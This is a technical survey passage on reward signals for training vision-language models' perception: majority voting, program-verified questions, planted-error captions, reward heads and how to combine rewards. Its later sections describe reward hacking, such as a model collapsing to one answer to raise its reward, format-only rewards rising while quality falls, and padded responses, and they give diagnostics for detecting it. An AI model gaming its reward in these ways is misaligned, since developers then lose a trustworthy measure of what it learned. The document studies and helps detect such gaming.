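Voting helps when the model is right more often than wrong. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five responses is right 84% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%.

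These figures apply to one image, and high average accuracy over many images does not guarantee the same benefit. Suppose the model always reads seven images in ten correctly and gives the same wrong answer every time for each of the other three. The vote is right for 70% of the images, no better than a single response. All the responses to an image also agree, so the model learns nothing from GRPO.

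Voting does harm when a misreading is common but not universal. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, give an example in which three of five responses count two mugs in a photograph that shows one. If the other two responses are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. With the true label, the wrong responses would get −0.82 and the correct ones +1.22, so the vote exactly reverses the update. Sampling more responses only makes the wrong majority more likely.

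*SIMIT* (2026) calculates that a majority answer with an initial probability of 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of remaining the majority through ten rounds of training with 32 responses each, whether it is right or wrong. The calculation assumes that the model trains on one question in isolation. In ordinary training, what the model learns from other images can still correct a wrong answer.

The table shows how MM-UPT affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on four visual mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 49.5 before training.

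| Training images | Known answers | Vote, human-written questions | Vote, model-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GeoQA | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| MMR1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.2 |

With human-written questions, training with voting matched or slightly beat training with known answers on two of the three datasets. In the last column, the model wrote each question from the image alone, so training used no human questions or answers. Some of these questions were about things not in the image, but the model still improved.

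Training with majority votes on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions that the model rarely answers correctly, instead lowered the average to 44.1. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend training on labelled data first and using votes only as a later refinement.

The benefit is also less certain outside mathematics. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used voting to train models on unlabelled memes. Voting raised the score for detecting propaganda in Arabic memes by 1.5 points but lowered the score for detecting hateful English memes by 1.0.

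### When wrong votes matter

Surprisingly, majority voting can work nearly as well as known answers even though many of its labels are wrong. When Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 generated questions, 24% of the majority-vote labels were incorrect.

Dylan P. (2026) offers an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, because training on the other questions changes the same parameters. Unrelated errors therefore tend to cancel out. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Wrong votes, like a teacher's misreadings, do the most damage when they follow a pattern.

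In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small text-only model trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer was 1. A developer can detect this kind of collapse without labels by checking whether the same answer is becoming more common across unrelated questions, but detecting a shared misreading of images takes at least a small labelled sample.

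### Computing the answer from checked facts

Heakl and colleagues avoid the vote with a method named VQS. The model first transcribes an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects or a table of chart values. A fixed program uses the record to write a question and compute its answer, for instance by counting the entries for mugs. The model then checks each fact behind the answer separately against the image and confirms or rejects it.

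People judged 94% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting and 82% when a model judge chose from the same candidate answers used in the vote. But the checks are stricter and kept only 76% of the questions, while voting kept 92%.

The same checks can improve the transcriptions. The model writes four transcriptions of each image and learns to imitate the one with the highest share of confirmed facts, if it is clearly better than the average of the four. Heakl and colleagues compared the transcriptions with human annotations using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Training raised F1 by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams. Unlike the MM-UPT results, these gains are direct evidence of better perception.

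Training on the program's questions also raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average on ten benchmarks from 59.2 to 62.4. Without the transcription training, the average fell to 58.0. The method still requires someone to write the question templates, and because the same model transcribes and checks, it may confirm a mistake that it makes every time.

### Five signals in SR-MCR

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, score the whole response instead of comparing final answers. Their method, SR-MCR, computes five signals from each response with small, frozen tools. The reward is

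R = Σ λₖ sₖ

where sₖ is signal k, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weights λₖ add up to 1. More reliable signals get larger weights. A developer can estimate reliability from a small labelled sample or, without labels, from how stable each signal is.

The table describes the signals and shows the average score on six benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues removed each one:

| Signal removed | What it measures | 3B model | 7B model |
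|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| Semantic consistency | Similarity in meaning between the reasoning and the answer | 73.9 | 80.5 |
| Lexical fidelity | Word overlap between the reasoning and the answer | 74.1 | 80.9 |
| Non-redundancy | Absence of repeated phrases | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| Visual grounding | CLIP similarity between things mentioned and regions of the image | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Step coherence | Whether each step follows from the one before | 71.8 | 78.1 |

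Before training, the two models averaged 70.7 and 74.8. Visual grounding and step coherence matter most, and a reward based on only those two raised the 7B model to 80.7.

Visual grounding is the only one of the five signals that uses the image. An object detector outlines regions, and CLIP finds the region that best matches each thing the response mentions. This can reveal when the response mentions an object that is not in the image, but it may miss miscounts, because "one mug" and "two mugs" may match the same region equally well. The other four signals can all be high for a coherent argument based on a misread image.

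The benchmark gains are also weak evidence of better perception. More than 40% of the 7B model's total gain came from MMMU, the test of university subjects, where its score rose from 50.3 to 67.6. On V\*, the test of small details, its score rose from 78.5 to 80.6, or about four more correct answers out of 191.

It is unclear how well SR-MCR works without reference answers. Zhang and colleagues write that training needs none, but also that the method falls back on three signals when they are missing, and their ablations do not include that version. They also adjust the reward according to the model's confidence, and removing this adjustment lowered the 7B average to 79.6. However, they describe the adjustment as reducing the reward for very confident responses in the main text, but for unconfident ones in the appendix.

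The external tools seem to help. When the model rated its own reasoning instead, it scored 77.8 on V\*, slightly below its starting score. On HallusionBench it scored 46.1, compared with 59.4 for SR-MCR. The paper gives two starting scores for HallusionBench, 48.3 and 56.0, so self-rating lowered the result by either 2.2 or 9.9 points. This fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at spotting their own errors.

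### Finding a planted error

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns captions into a perception task with a known solution. GPT-4 changes one detail in each of a set of detailed human-written captions, which average 196 words. The model in training receives the image and the altered caption and has to quote the wrong words. A program compares the quotation with the recorded change, so the reward is exact and needs no judge.

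Finding the change can require checking the whole caption against the image. The method trains perception through this separate task rather than by scoring the model's own descriptions, in the hope that the skill carries over.

The table compares Qwen2.5-VL before and after this training on three measures: the average across eight general benchmarks, the share of captions that mention an object not in the image, and accuracy at finding planted errors in 607 new captions.

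| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General average | 50.6 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Captions with a false object (%) | 28.0 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 21.0 |
| Planted errors found (%) | 21.9 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 43.0 |

The 72B model hardly improved at the task itself, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training errors that were too easy for it. Both models got worse at finding errors in spatial relations and in text shown in the image, and the 72B model's accuracy on text errors fell from 54% to 25%. Wang and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data, which is a reason to check the mix of error types before training. They did not compare ViCrit with answer-only training, so it is unclear which improves a model more.

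The method avoids perception labels only if someone has already written good captions. If a caption already contains a mistake, the model gets no reward for finding that mistake instead of the planted one. Developers should also test whether the model can find the planted errors without the image. If it can, some of them are detectable from odd wording alone.

ViCrit uses GPT-4 to make the changes, but the model being trained can make them itself. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) describes PROVE, a method in which one model alters a caption, checks the altered caption against the image, repairs it and checks the repair. An alteration earns more reward if the model accepts the altered caption or rejects the repair, which pushes the model towards errors that are hard for it.

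PROVE raised Qwen3.5-2B's average on four tests of detailed image-text matching from 83.2 to 86.9. Training on errors prepared in advance gave 85.0, and training on a larger model's judgments gave 86.3. But scores on MMMU and MathVista fell. Huang, Du and Snoek also warn that a model that checks its own work can reinforce its own misreadings. PROVE also needs accurate captions to start from.

### A small head on a frozen model

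Altered captions can also train a reward model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues keep a Qwen3-VL model frozen and add a linear head that scores responses. The frozen model processes the image, the question and a response. The head takes the model's internal vectors at an intermediate layer, averages them over the response to get a vector h, and computes

s = w · h

Only w is trained, and for the 2B model it contains 2,048 numbers. If a real caption scores s⁺ and an altered one s⁻, the loss for the pair is

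−log σ(0.1 (s⁺ − s⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the real caption's lead grows. Li and colleagues used human preference labels only to choose the layer.

Changing one fact in a caption keeps the author and style the same and the length nearly the same, so the head has little to learn from except that fact. A head trained instead to prefer human captions to the model's own scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, probably because it had learned to recognize a writing style.

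With a 32B model, the head trained on altered captions chose the better of two responses 72.4% of the time on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The two were nearly equal on Multimodal RewardBench, at 73.3% and 72.8%, and about equal on MMRB2. The frozen model scored higher than the head on MMRB2 when asked to judge the responses directly (64.6 against 59.9), but that requires generating text.

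Accuracy on VL-RewardBench did not predict which head was best at choosing among 16 responses. On difficult questions about photographs, the 8B model's majority answer was wrong 32% of the time. Choosing with the 2B head instead of the majority vote raised accuracy by 10.8 points, while the 8B head raised it by only 7.2, although the 8B head scored higher on the benchmark. An untrained method that favours responses the model considers probable gained 9.2 points, even though such methods score only 52% to 57% on the benchmark.

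Majority voting beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points on MathVista and MMMU, where agreement between responses is a better guide to correctness. A scorer's usefulness therefore depends on the mistakes in the responses it ranks.

There is little evidence yet on training with these heads. Li and colleagues ran one round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of its own captions, with one caption in each pair marked as better. The share of captions with a false object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when the head chose the better caption, but it also fell to 41.2% when the choice was random. Li and colleagues did not use the head as a reward in GRPO.

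### Agreement or perception

These methods differ most in how they treat a misreading that the model makes every time:

| Method | What it checks | A misreading the model always makes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Never penalized |
| SR-MCR | Mostly agreement within a response, plus a coarse image check | Penalized only if the object matches no region well |
| VQS | Single facts against the image, by the same model | Probably confirmed |
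| ViCrit | Perception of a planted error | Penalized if it hides the planted error |
| Linear head | Fit between image and response, through a frozen model's vision | May go unnoticed if the frozen model shares it |

Majority voting is worth using mainly to make a model's reasoning more reliable on questions it already answers correctly most of the time. ViCrit is the better choice for improving perception if accurate captions are available. Without them, VQS suits charts and diagrams, whose content fits easily into a record. The linear head is best for ranking a model's responses, once a developer has tested it on responses from the same model. SR-MCR's image check can help reduce invented objects, but its other signals should not count as evidence of perception.

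Labelling the answers to about a hundred questions can help a developer choose a training signal. The developer samples several responses to each question and looks at the wrong ones. If they are scattered among different answers, voting will usually filter them out. If they cluster on the same wrong answer, the signal has to come from outside the model's own responses, for example from human-written captions or a few hand-checked labels.

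## Combining the perception reward with the answer reward

A model that describes images well can still answer questions badly, so developers normally use a perception reward alongside the outcome reward. The simplest method is to add them. Wu and colleagues use the weighted sum

R = αP + (1 − α)O

where P is the perception reward, O is the outcome reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary answer-only training, and α = 1 ignores the answer.

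### A group of four responses

Suppose a model writes four responses to one question. One reads the image correctly and gets the right answer. Another also reads it correctly but then makes a reasoning error and answers wrongly. The other two get both parts wrong. The table shows the advantage of each response under GRPO:

| Response | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right description, right answer | +1.73 | +1.70 | +1.51 | +1.00 |
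| Right description, wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.24 | +0.30 | +1.00 |
| Both wrong (each of two responses) | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

At α = 0, training discourages the response with the correct description but the wrong answer as strongly as it discourages the two misreadings. At α = 0.5, the four rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a population standard deviation of 0.415. The response with the correct description but the wrong answer has an advantage of (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.415, or +0.30, so training reinforces it. In this group, its advantage is positive when α is above 1/3.

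But the advantage applies to every token in the response, so at α = 0.5 training also reinforces the faulty reasoning that follows the correct description. A response that misreads the image and guesses the right answer gets the same reward, 0.5. The lucky guess earns more than the correct description with faulty reasoning if α is below 0.5, and less if α is above it.

### How much weight to give perception

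Wu and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on the graph-colouring and Sudoku puzzles, using true labels for the perception reward. The table compares the best of these with answer-only training, by the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Puzzle and model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Best non-zero α | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B | 10.2 | 18.8 | 22.4 | +3.6 |
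| Graph colouring, InternVL3.5-2B | 15.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 | +2.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | 18.4 | 50.6 | 56.6 | +6.0 |
| Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B | 14.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 | −1.6 |

Larger weights on the perception reward tended to improve perception and weaken reasoning over the same 100 training steps. An intermediate weight gave the best results in most settings.

These gains are less certain than they look. With 500 test puzzles, a change of 2.0 points is ten puzzles, and nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Wu and colleagues repeated the Sudoku run with α = 0.8 five times, accuracy averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the other runs vary as much, picking the best result from four weights would produce an average gain of about two points over a single answer-only run, even if the weight had no effect.

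The 2.0-point gain could therefore be entirely luck, and so could part of the 3.6-point gain. For InternVL3.5-2B on Sudoku, all four weights scored below answer-only training. The best evidence that the perception reward helps comes from the repeated Sudoku runs, which average 4.1 points above Qwen3-VL-2B's answer-only result, although that result is from a single run.

### Results with substitute rewards

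Wu and colleagues then replaced the true labels with substitutes, for Qwen3-VL-2B on graph colouring. They kept α at 0.5:

| Perception reward | Puzzles solved (%) | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 18.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| Self-reward, N = 1 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 27.6 |
| Teacher | 21.0 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
| True labels | 22.4 | 25.4 | 30.0 |

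The model solved 11 more puzzles with the teacher reward than with the outcome reward alone, and two fewer with the self-reward. No single gap in the table is large enough to rule out chance. However, the four perception accuracies fall in the same order as the rewards' correlations with true perception, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

Reasoning accuracy fell with every perception reward, most of all with the self-reward, from 31.0% to 27.6%. A likely cause of the larger drop is that half of the reward depends on the solver's separate attempt, which can succeed or fail by chance, regardless of the reasoning in the response.

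A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Assume that the two rewards in the sum vary equally and are related only through the correctness of the description. With the correlations measured on this puzzle, an equal mixture would have these correlations with the description and the answer:

| Reward | Correlation with a right description | Correlation with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.35 | 1.00 |
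| Mixed with self-reward, N = 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mixed with self-reward, N = 4 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Mixed with teacher | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mixed with true labels | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Every mixture of the two rewards weakens the signal about the answer. Adding the teacher reward more than doubles the correlation with perception, while adding a single secondary rollout raises it only slightly. The training code may also have contributed to the self-reward's poor result, because Wu and colleagues used the Vision-SR1 code for that run and standard code for the teacher reward.

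They also tested the sum on real images, with a yes-or-no judge as the perception reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on the Vision-SR1 data, then trained it by reinforcement learning with α = 0.5, which they did not tune:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | Outcome reward only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, vision-heavy questions | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 22.6 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
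| HallusionBench | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |

Answer-only training did not improve the score on the MathVerse questions, where most of the information is in the diagram, and adding the judge raised it by 1.3 points. A reward that improves perception should help on both these questions and HallusionBench, but the judge made no difference on HallusionBench. Just and colleagues saw a large gain on that benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge, so a stronger judge might have done better here too. The gains on the other two benchmarks are small enough to be due to chance.

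### Why the exact weight can matter little

Xiao and colleagues found that Perception-R1 was not sensitive to the weight of the perception reward, γ. They gave the answer reward a weight of 0.9 and tried γ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All the non-zero values gave similar averages over eight benchmarks, and all did better than no perception reward.

They attribute this to GRPO's rescaling of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four responses in a group have the right answer but state all, two thirds, one third and none of the reference facts. Their total rewards differ only by γ times these shares. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9. At γ = 0, they are all zero. Raising γ from zero to a small value therefore has a large effect on such groups, but raising it further has no effect.

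The weight still matters when some answers are right and others wrong. In the group of four described earlier, the correct description with the wrong answer gets −0.42 at γ = 0.1 and +0.30 at γ = 0.9. Xiao and colleagues tested a range corresponding to α from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves out the high weights at which the answer has little influence. Their result suggests that a developer can start anywhere in this range and doesn't need many tuning runs.

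Because of the same rescaling, a poor perception reward can do harm even at a small weight. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, about a third of groups of five contain no right answer. In those groups, the perception reward alone determines which responses training reinforces, even at α = 0.01. A developer who distrusts the reward can skip dividing by the standard deviation. The perception reward's influence then shrinks with its weight in every group.

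### A separate advantage for each reward

The weighted sum gives the description and the reasoning the same advantage, even when only one of them is right. Vision-SR1 instead calculates two advantages, one from the answer rewards and one from the description rewards. Li and colleagues argue that adding the rewards produces an "entangled" signal, because the sum does not show which part earned the credit. They also keep the two policy losses and drift penalties separate, and weight each policy loss by 0.5.

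In the group of four, the answer rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The description rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If each advantage applies only to its own part of the response, the response with a correct description and a wrong answer rightly gets +1 for its description and −0.58 for its reasoning.

Calculating the advantages separately achieves this only if each advantage is then applied to the right tokens. If a developer instead averages them and applies the result to the whole response, every token gets +0.21, much like the +0.30 from the weighted sum.

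The Vision-SR1 paper is unclear about which tokens each advantage applies to. Its formulas apply the visual advantage to the tokens of the secondary rollout, where the description is part of the prompt rather than the model's output. If the formulas are taken literally, the visual reward would train the solver's reasoning, and only the answer reward would train the description. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe each reward as training its own component. Anyone adapting the method would need to check the code to see which tokens each advantage reaches.

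Their main results don't show what the separation adds, because the version without it also lacks the self-reward. Just and colleagues found only small differences among three ways of combining a judge's verdict with the answer reward.

### Sparing the description when only the reasoning fails

MoCA keeps the sum but adjusts the advantage of the description tokens when the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues use R = O + 0.3P and subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If the answer is wrong, the advantage A of each description token becomes

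- A + 0.2|A| if the solver could answer from the description, and
- A − 0.2|A| if it could not.

The reasoning tokens keep the original advantage. In the group of four, the rewards are 1.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4. The response with the right description and wrong answer has an advantage of −0.10, which the rule changes to −0.08 for its description tokens. The two responses that misread the image each have an advantage of −0.40, which becomes −0.48 for their description tokens.

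The rule therefore reduces the penalty on a correct description by only a fifth. When every answer in a group is wrong, a description that passes can have a positive advantage, which the rule raises by a fifth. The faulty reasoning after the description also keeps its positive advantage, so the rule doesn't fix this problem with the weighted sum.

The table averages the results of Wang and colleagues over their six perception and document benchmarks and their three reasoning benchmarks:

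| Training | Perception and documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| Simple sum | 61.8 | 53.1 |
| Sum with adjusted description tokens | 64.1 | 53.3 |

The adjustment adds 2.2 points on perception and documents, slightly more than the perception reward adds. This is a surprisingly large gain for a 20% change to the advantages of some tokens in failed responses. The gain appears on all six benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation, but establishing its size would take repeated runs. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so the trade-off seen with the puzzles is barely visible here, perhaps because the perception weight is low.

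When the solver fails on a sufficient description, it returns 0, and the formula applies the extra penalty to a description it should protect. The solver made this mistake on 14% of the sufficient descriptions in Wang and colleagues' comparison with human verdicts. They argue that protecting correct descriptions also makes training robust to the solver's mistakes, but in this case, the most common one, the formula makes training less robust. A developer with an unreliable solver could keep the protection and drop the extra penalty.

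### Comparing perception steps only with each other

Some models go back and forth between looking and reasoning, so their responses have no separate description to reward. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, score every step of such a response by how much it raises the model's confidence in the known answer:

1. A program splits the response into steps at line breaks and sentence endings.
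2. After each step, the model calculates the log-probability of the correct answer. The rise since the previous step is that step's gain.
3. Each step's score is its own gain plus the gains of later steps, with less weight on those further away.
4. The model calculates how probable each step is with the real image and with a blank white one. A large difference suggests that the step depends on the image.
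5. A clustering method divides the steps into perception and reasoning, and the program rescales the scores from 0 to 1 within each type.

The final advantage is 0.7 times the usual outcome advantage plus 0.3 times the rescaled score.

The separate rescaling matters because scores for the two types of step can have very different ranges. Suppose reasoning steps score between −4 and 4 and perception steps between −0.5 and 0.5. If they are rescaled together, the worst perception step gets 0.44 and the best 0.56, so training hardly distinguishes them. Separate rescaling gives them 0 and 1.

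To check the automatic division of steps into perception and reasoning, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps of 10,000 responses. GPT-5 labeled 31.4% of the steps as perception, and the automatic division matched its labels 76.2% of the time. Labeling every step as reasoning would have matched 68.6% of the time, so the division is informative but far from exact.

The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks. All the methods except GRPO use the confidence scores. The random division assigns steps to the two types by chance.

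| Model | Answer-only GRPO | All steps rescaled together | Random division | Division by image dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.5 | not reported | 59.1 |

Separating the steps by image dependence gave the best average for all three models, though it beat joint rescaling by less than one point in each case. The gain may not come from better perception. Compared with GRPO, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 69.3 to 70.6 on MathVerse but fell from 71.2 to 70.7 on RealWorldQA, which tests everyday perception. The score also rewards any progress towards the correct answer, so a misreading still earns credit if it makes that answer seem more likely.

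PDCR needs no teacher or secondary rollouts. Calculating the confidence scores makes each training step take about 1.5 times as much compute as with GRPO, and identifying the perception steps adds a little more. PDCR and Vision-SR1 used the same training data and benchmarks, and they improved on their own answer-only baselines by almost the same amount. With the 3B Qwen2.5-VL model, PDCR gained 1.6 points and Vision-SR1 gained 1.7. With the 7B model, they gained 1.4 and 1.5 points respectively.

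### Perception first, reasoning second

A developer can also train on the two rewards one after the other instead of combining them. PeBR-R1 does this, which amounts to setting α close to 1 in the first stage and to 0 in the second. Its perception stage uses easy questions, and the reasoning stage that follows uses questions the model only sometimes answers correctly.

Chen and colleagues compared the two stages with other ways of training the same 7B model on the same questions:

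| Training | MathVista accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.8 |
| Reasoning rewards only | 73.9 |
| Perception and reasoning rewards together | 72.7 |
| Perception first, then reasoning | 76.0 |

In PeBR-R1, training on the perception and answer rewards at once did worse than leaving out the perception reward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two goals. But adding a perception reward to the outcome reward helped in MoCA and Perception-R1, so the two goals don't always interfere. The quality of the reward may explain the difference. Nearly half of PeBR-R1's perception reward is CLIP similarity, which barely changes with small errors. In joint training, that noise affects which reasoning the model learns, whereas in two-stage training, the reasoning stage rewards only answers and format.

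If this explanation is right, training in two stages helps most when the perception reward is weak. The evidence comes from only one benchmark, and a different balance of rewards might have improved the joint run. The first stage also needs safeguards because it has no answer reward to constrain it. Without the length term, responses averaged 486 tokens and MathVista accuracy fell below its starting point, to 69.1%. With the term, responses averaged 359 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.4%.

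A developer who has perception labels for a couple of thousand images can start even earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues used a method called NGDiff, which gives the description the weight

λ = (1/‖g_p‖) / (1/‖g_p‖ + 1/‖g_r‖)

where ‖g_p‖ and ‖g_r‖ are the sizes of the gradients from the description and the reasoning. If the reasoning gradient is three times as large, the description gets a weight of 0.75. The method recalculates the weight for every batch, so nobody has to tune it.

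With NGDiff, fine-tuning alone brought Qwen3-VL-2B to 25.0% on graph colouring, compared with 22.4% after reinforcement learning with true labels. On Sudoku, fine-tuning reached only 22.0%, compared with 56.6% after reinforcement learning. On real images, NGDiff raised the HallusionBench score from 61.2 to 64.5, slightly above the 63.6 after reinforcement learning with the judge, but did not change the MathVerse score. Balanced fine-tuning is therefore worth trying before a perception reward, although Wu and colleagues did not report whether combining the two gives a larger gain than either alone.

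## Checking that perception improved and not only the reward

Training on a perception reward nearly always raises that reward, whether or not the model reads images any better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher substitute reward means a lower true one, and this stage can follow real progress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested this on text, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and other reward models for the training signal. As the language model moved further from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while its training score kept rising. A developer who watches only the training score can therefore train past the best version of the model without noticing.

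### Reward curves that flatten early

Xiao and colleagues trained the same 7B student with text-only judges of several sizes, which all checked responses against the same lists of facts. The student's benchmark scores fell steadily as the judges got smaller, and the 7B judge described earlier left it below its starting point on MathVerse and MathVision. These are single runs, but the steady decline makes chance a less likely explanation. The perception reward also climbed faster and levelled off earlier with weak judges, as it did with the 32B judge that scored responses against the image.

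An early plateau in reward can also mean that training is going well. When Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on coordinate plots, the reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on held-out plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75. The reward was based on known answers, so the model could hardly get a high reward without finding the right point. A plateau is therefore a reason to check a separate measure of perception.

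Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that reward can rise while responses get worse or barely improve. They trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that depended only on the form of the response and favoured refusals. For a 2B model, the reward rose during training, but a separate judge rated the responses nearly a full point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those from before reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, on charts, a reward for format alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Both rewards were deliberately crude, so these results don't indicate how large the gap would be with a carefully designed perception reward.

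Yao and colleagues also calculate a newly rewarded failure rate. This is the share of responses that the separate judge classes as reward hacking, counting only cases where the trained model earns more reward than before. For perception, a developer could count wrong descriptions instead. Suppose the trained model misdescribes 175 of 500 labelled images, or 35%. If the reward rose on 200 of the images and 90 of those descriptions are wrong, the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%.

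A higher failure rate among images whose reward rose than among all images is weak evidence that training is creating failures, because the reward can only rise where it was low before, and those images are probably harder than average. Comparing each description with the one the model wrote before training is safer. If a correct description became wrong and its reward rose, training has reinforced an error.

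### Longer and more repetitive responses

Without the length penalty, PeBR-R1's perception stage did not improve MathVista accuracy, and Chen and colleagues show that the average response length grew almost linearly with the number of training steps.

The penalty starts at 512 tokens, but responses averaged fewer than that even without it. The penalty probably works by discouraging a minority of very long responses, so a developer should plot the lengths of the longest tenth of responses as well as the mean length.

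Repetition has to be measured separately from length because a response can repeat itself without being unusually long. One option is to measure the share of five-word sequences that have already appeared in the same response. A 200-word response has 196 five-word sequences, so 49 repeats would give a rate of 25%. This measure would also catch the strings of repeated keywords that CLIP rewards can produce. Perception-R1 also penalizes repeated word sequences. Without that penalty, the student did slightly worse on WeMath than after answer-only training.

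Longer descriptions can be better. PeBR-R1's improved description of the banknote chart was longer because it listed all twelve values. On labelled images, a developer can compare the growth in length with the growth in correct facts. A stable length is less reassuring once a length penalty is in place, because the model can still pad its descriptions up to the limit.

### Measuring r again

The correlation between reward and perception can change as the model adapts to the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares early and fully trained versions of systems in four simulated environments. The correlation between substitute and true reward was lower for the fully trained versions but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The correlation was negative in only one environment, a traffic simulation.

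This is possible because Pearson's formula subtracts the average of each score. If training raises the average reward and lowers the average quality of descriptions, neither change appears directly in r. The table shows an invented example with a pass-or-fail reward:

| | Descriptions that are right | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Mean reward | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
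| After reward hacking | 40% | 95% | 55% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| After real improvement | 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The correlation falls further in the model that really improved, because its descriptions are now mostly right and there are few wrong ones for the reward to distinguish from them. A fall in r alone therefore can't show whether a model improved or was hacked. The share of wrong descriptions that pass is more informative, because it nearly doubles in the hacked model and stays the same in the improved one.

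With 300 labelled descriptions, half of them wrong, the margin of error on a pass rate of 30% is about 7 points if the descriptions are independent. That margin is small enough to detect the rise to 55%. A developer should use the same images for every measurement, never train on them, and calculate r within groups as before.

### Right answers after insufficient descriptions

Li and colleagues propose checking trained models with the language shortcut rate, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly even though its description of the image is insufficient. To test the description, a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives it and the question but not the image. The description counts as insufficient if the judge can't reach the correct answer.

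The table gives the rate in percent for Vision-SR1 and for the version without the self-reward. Lower is better.

| Benchmark | 3B, with self-reward | 3B, without | 7B, with self-reward | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| MMMU | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 10.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| VisNumBench | 5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| MathVerse | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
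| MATH-Vision | 8.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| HallusionBench | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Published average | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Plain mean of the seven | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In the published averages, the models trained with the self-reward score higher by 1.0 point at 3B and 0.3 at 7B. These averages don't match the unweighted means, which are tied at 7B, and the paper does not explain how it weights the benchmarks. The 7B model trained with the self-reward scores lower on three benchmarks, including RealWorldQA, which tests everyday perception.

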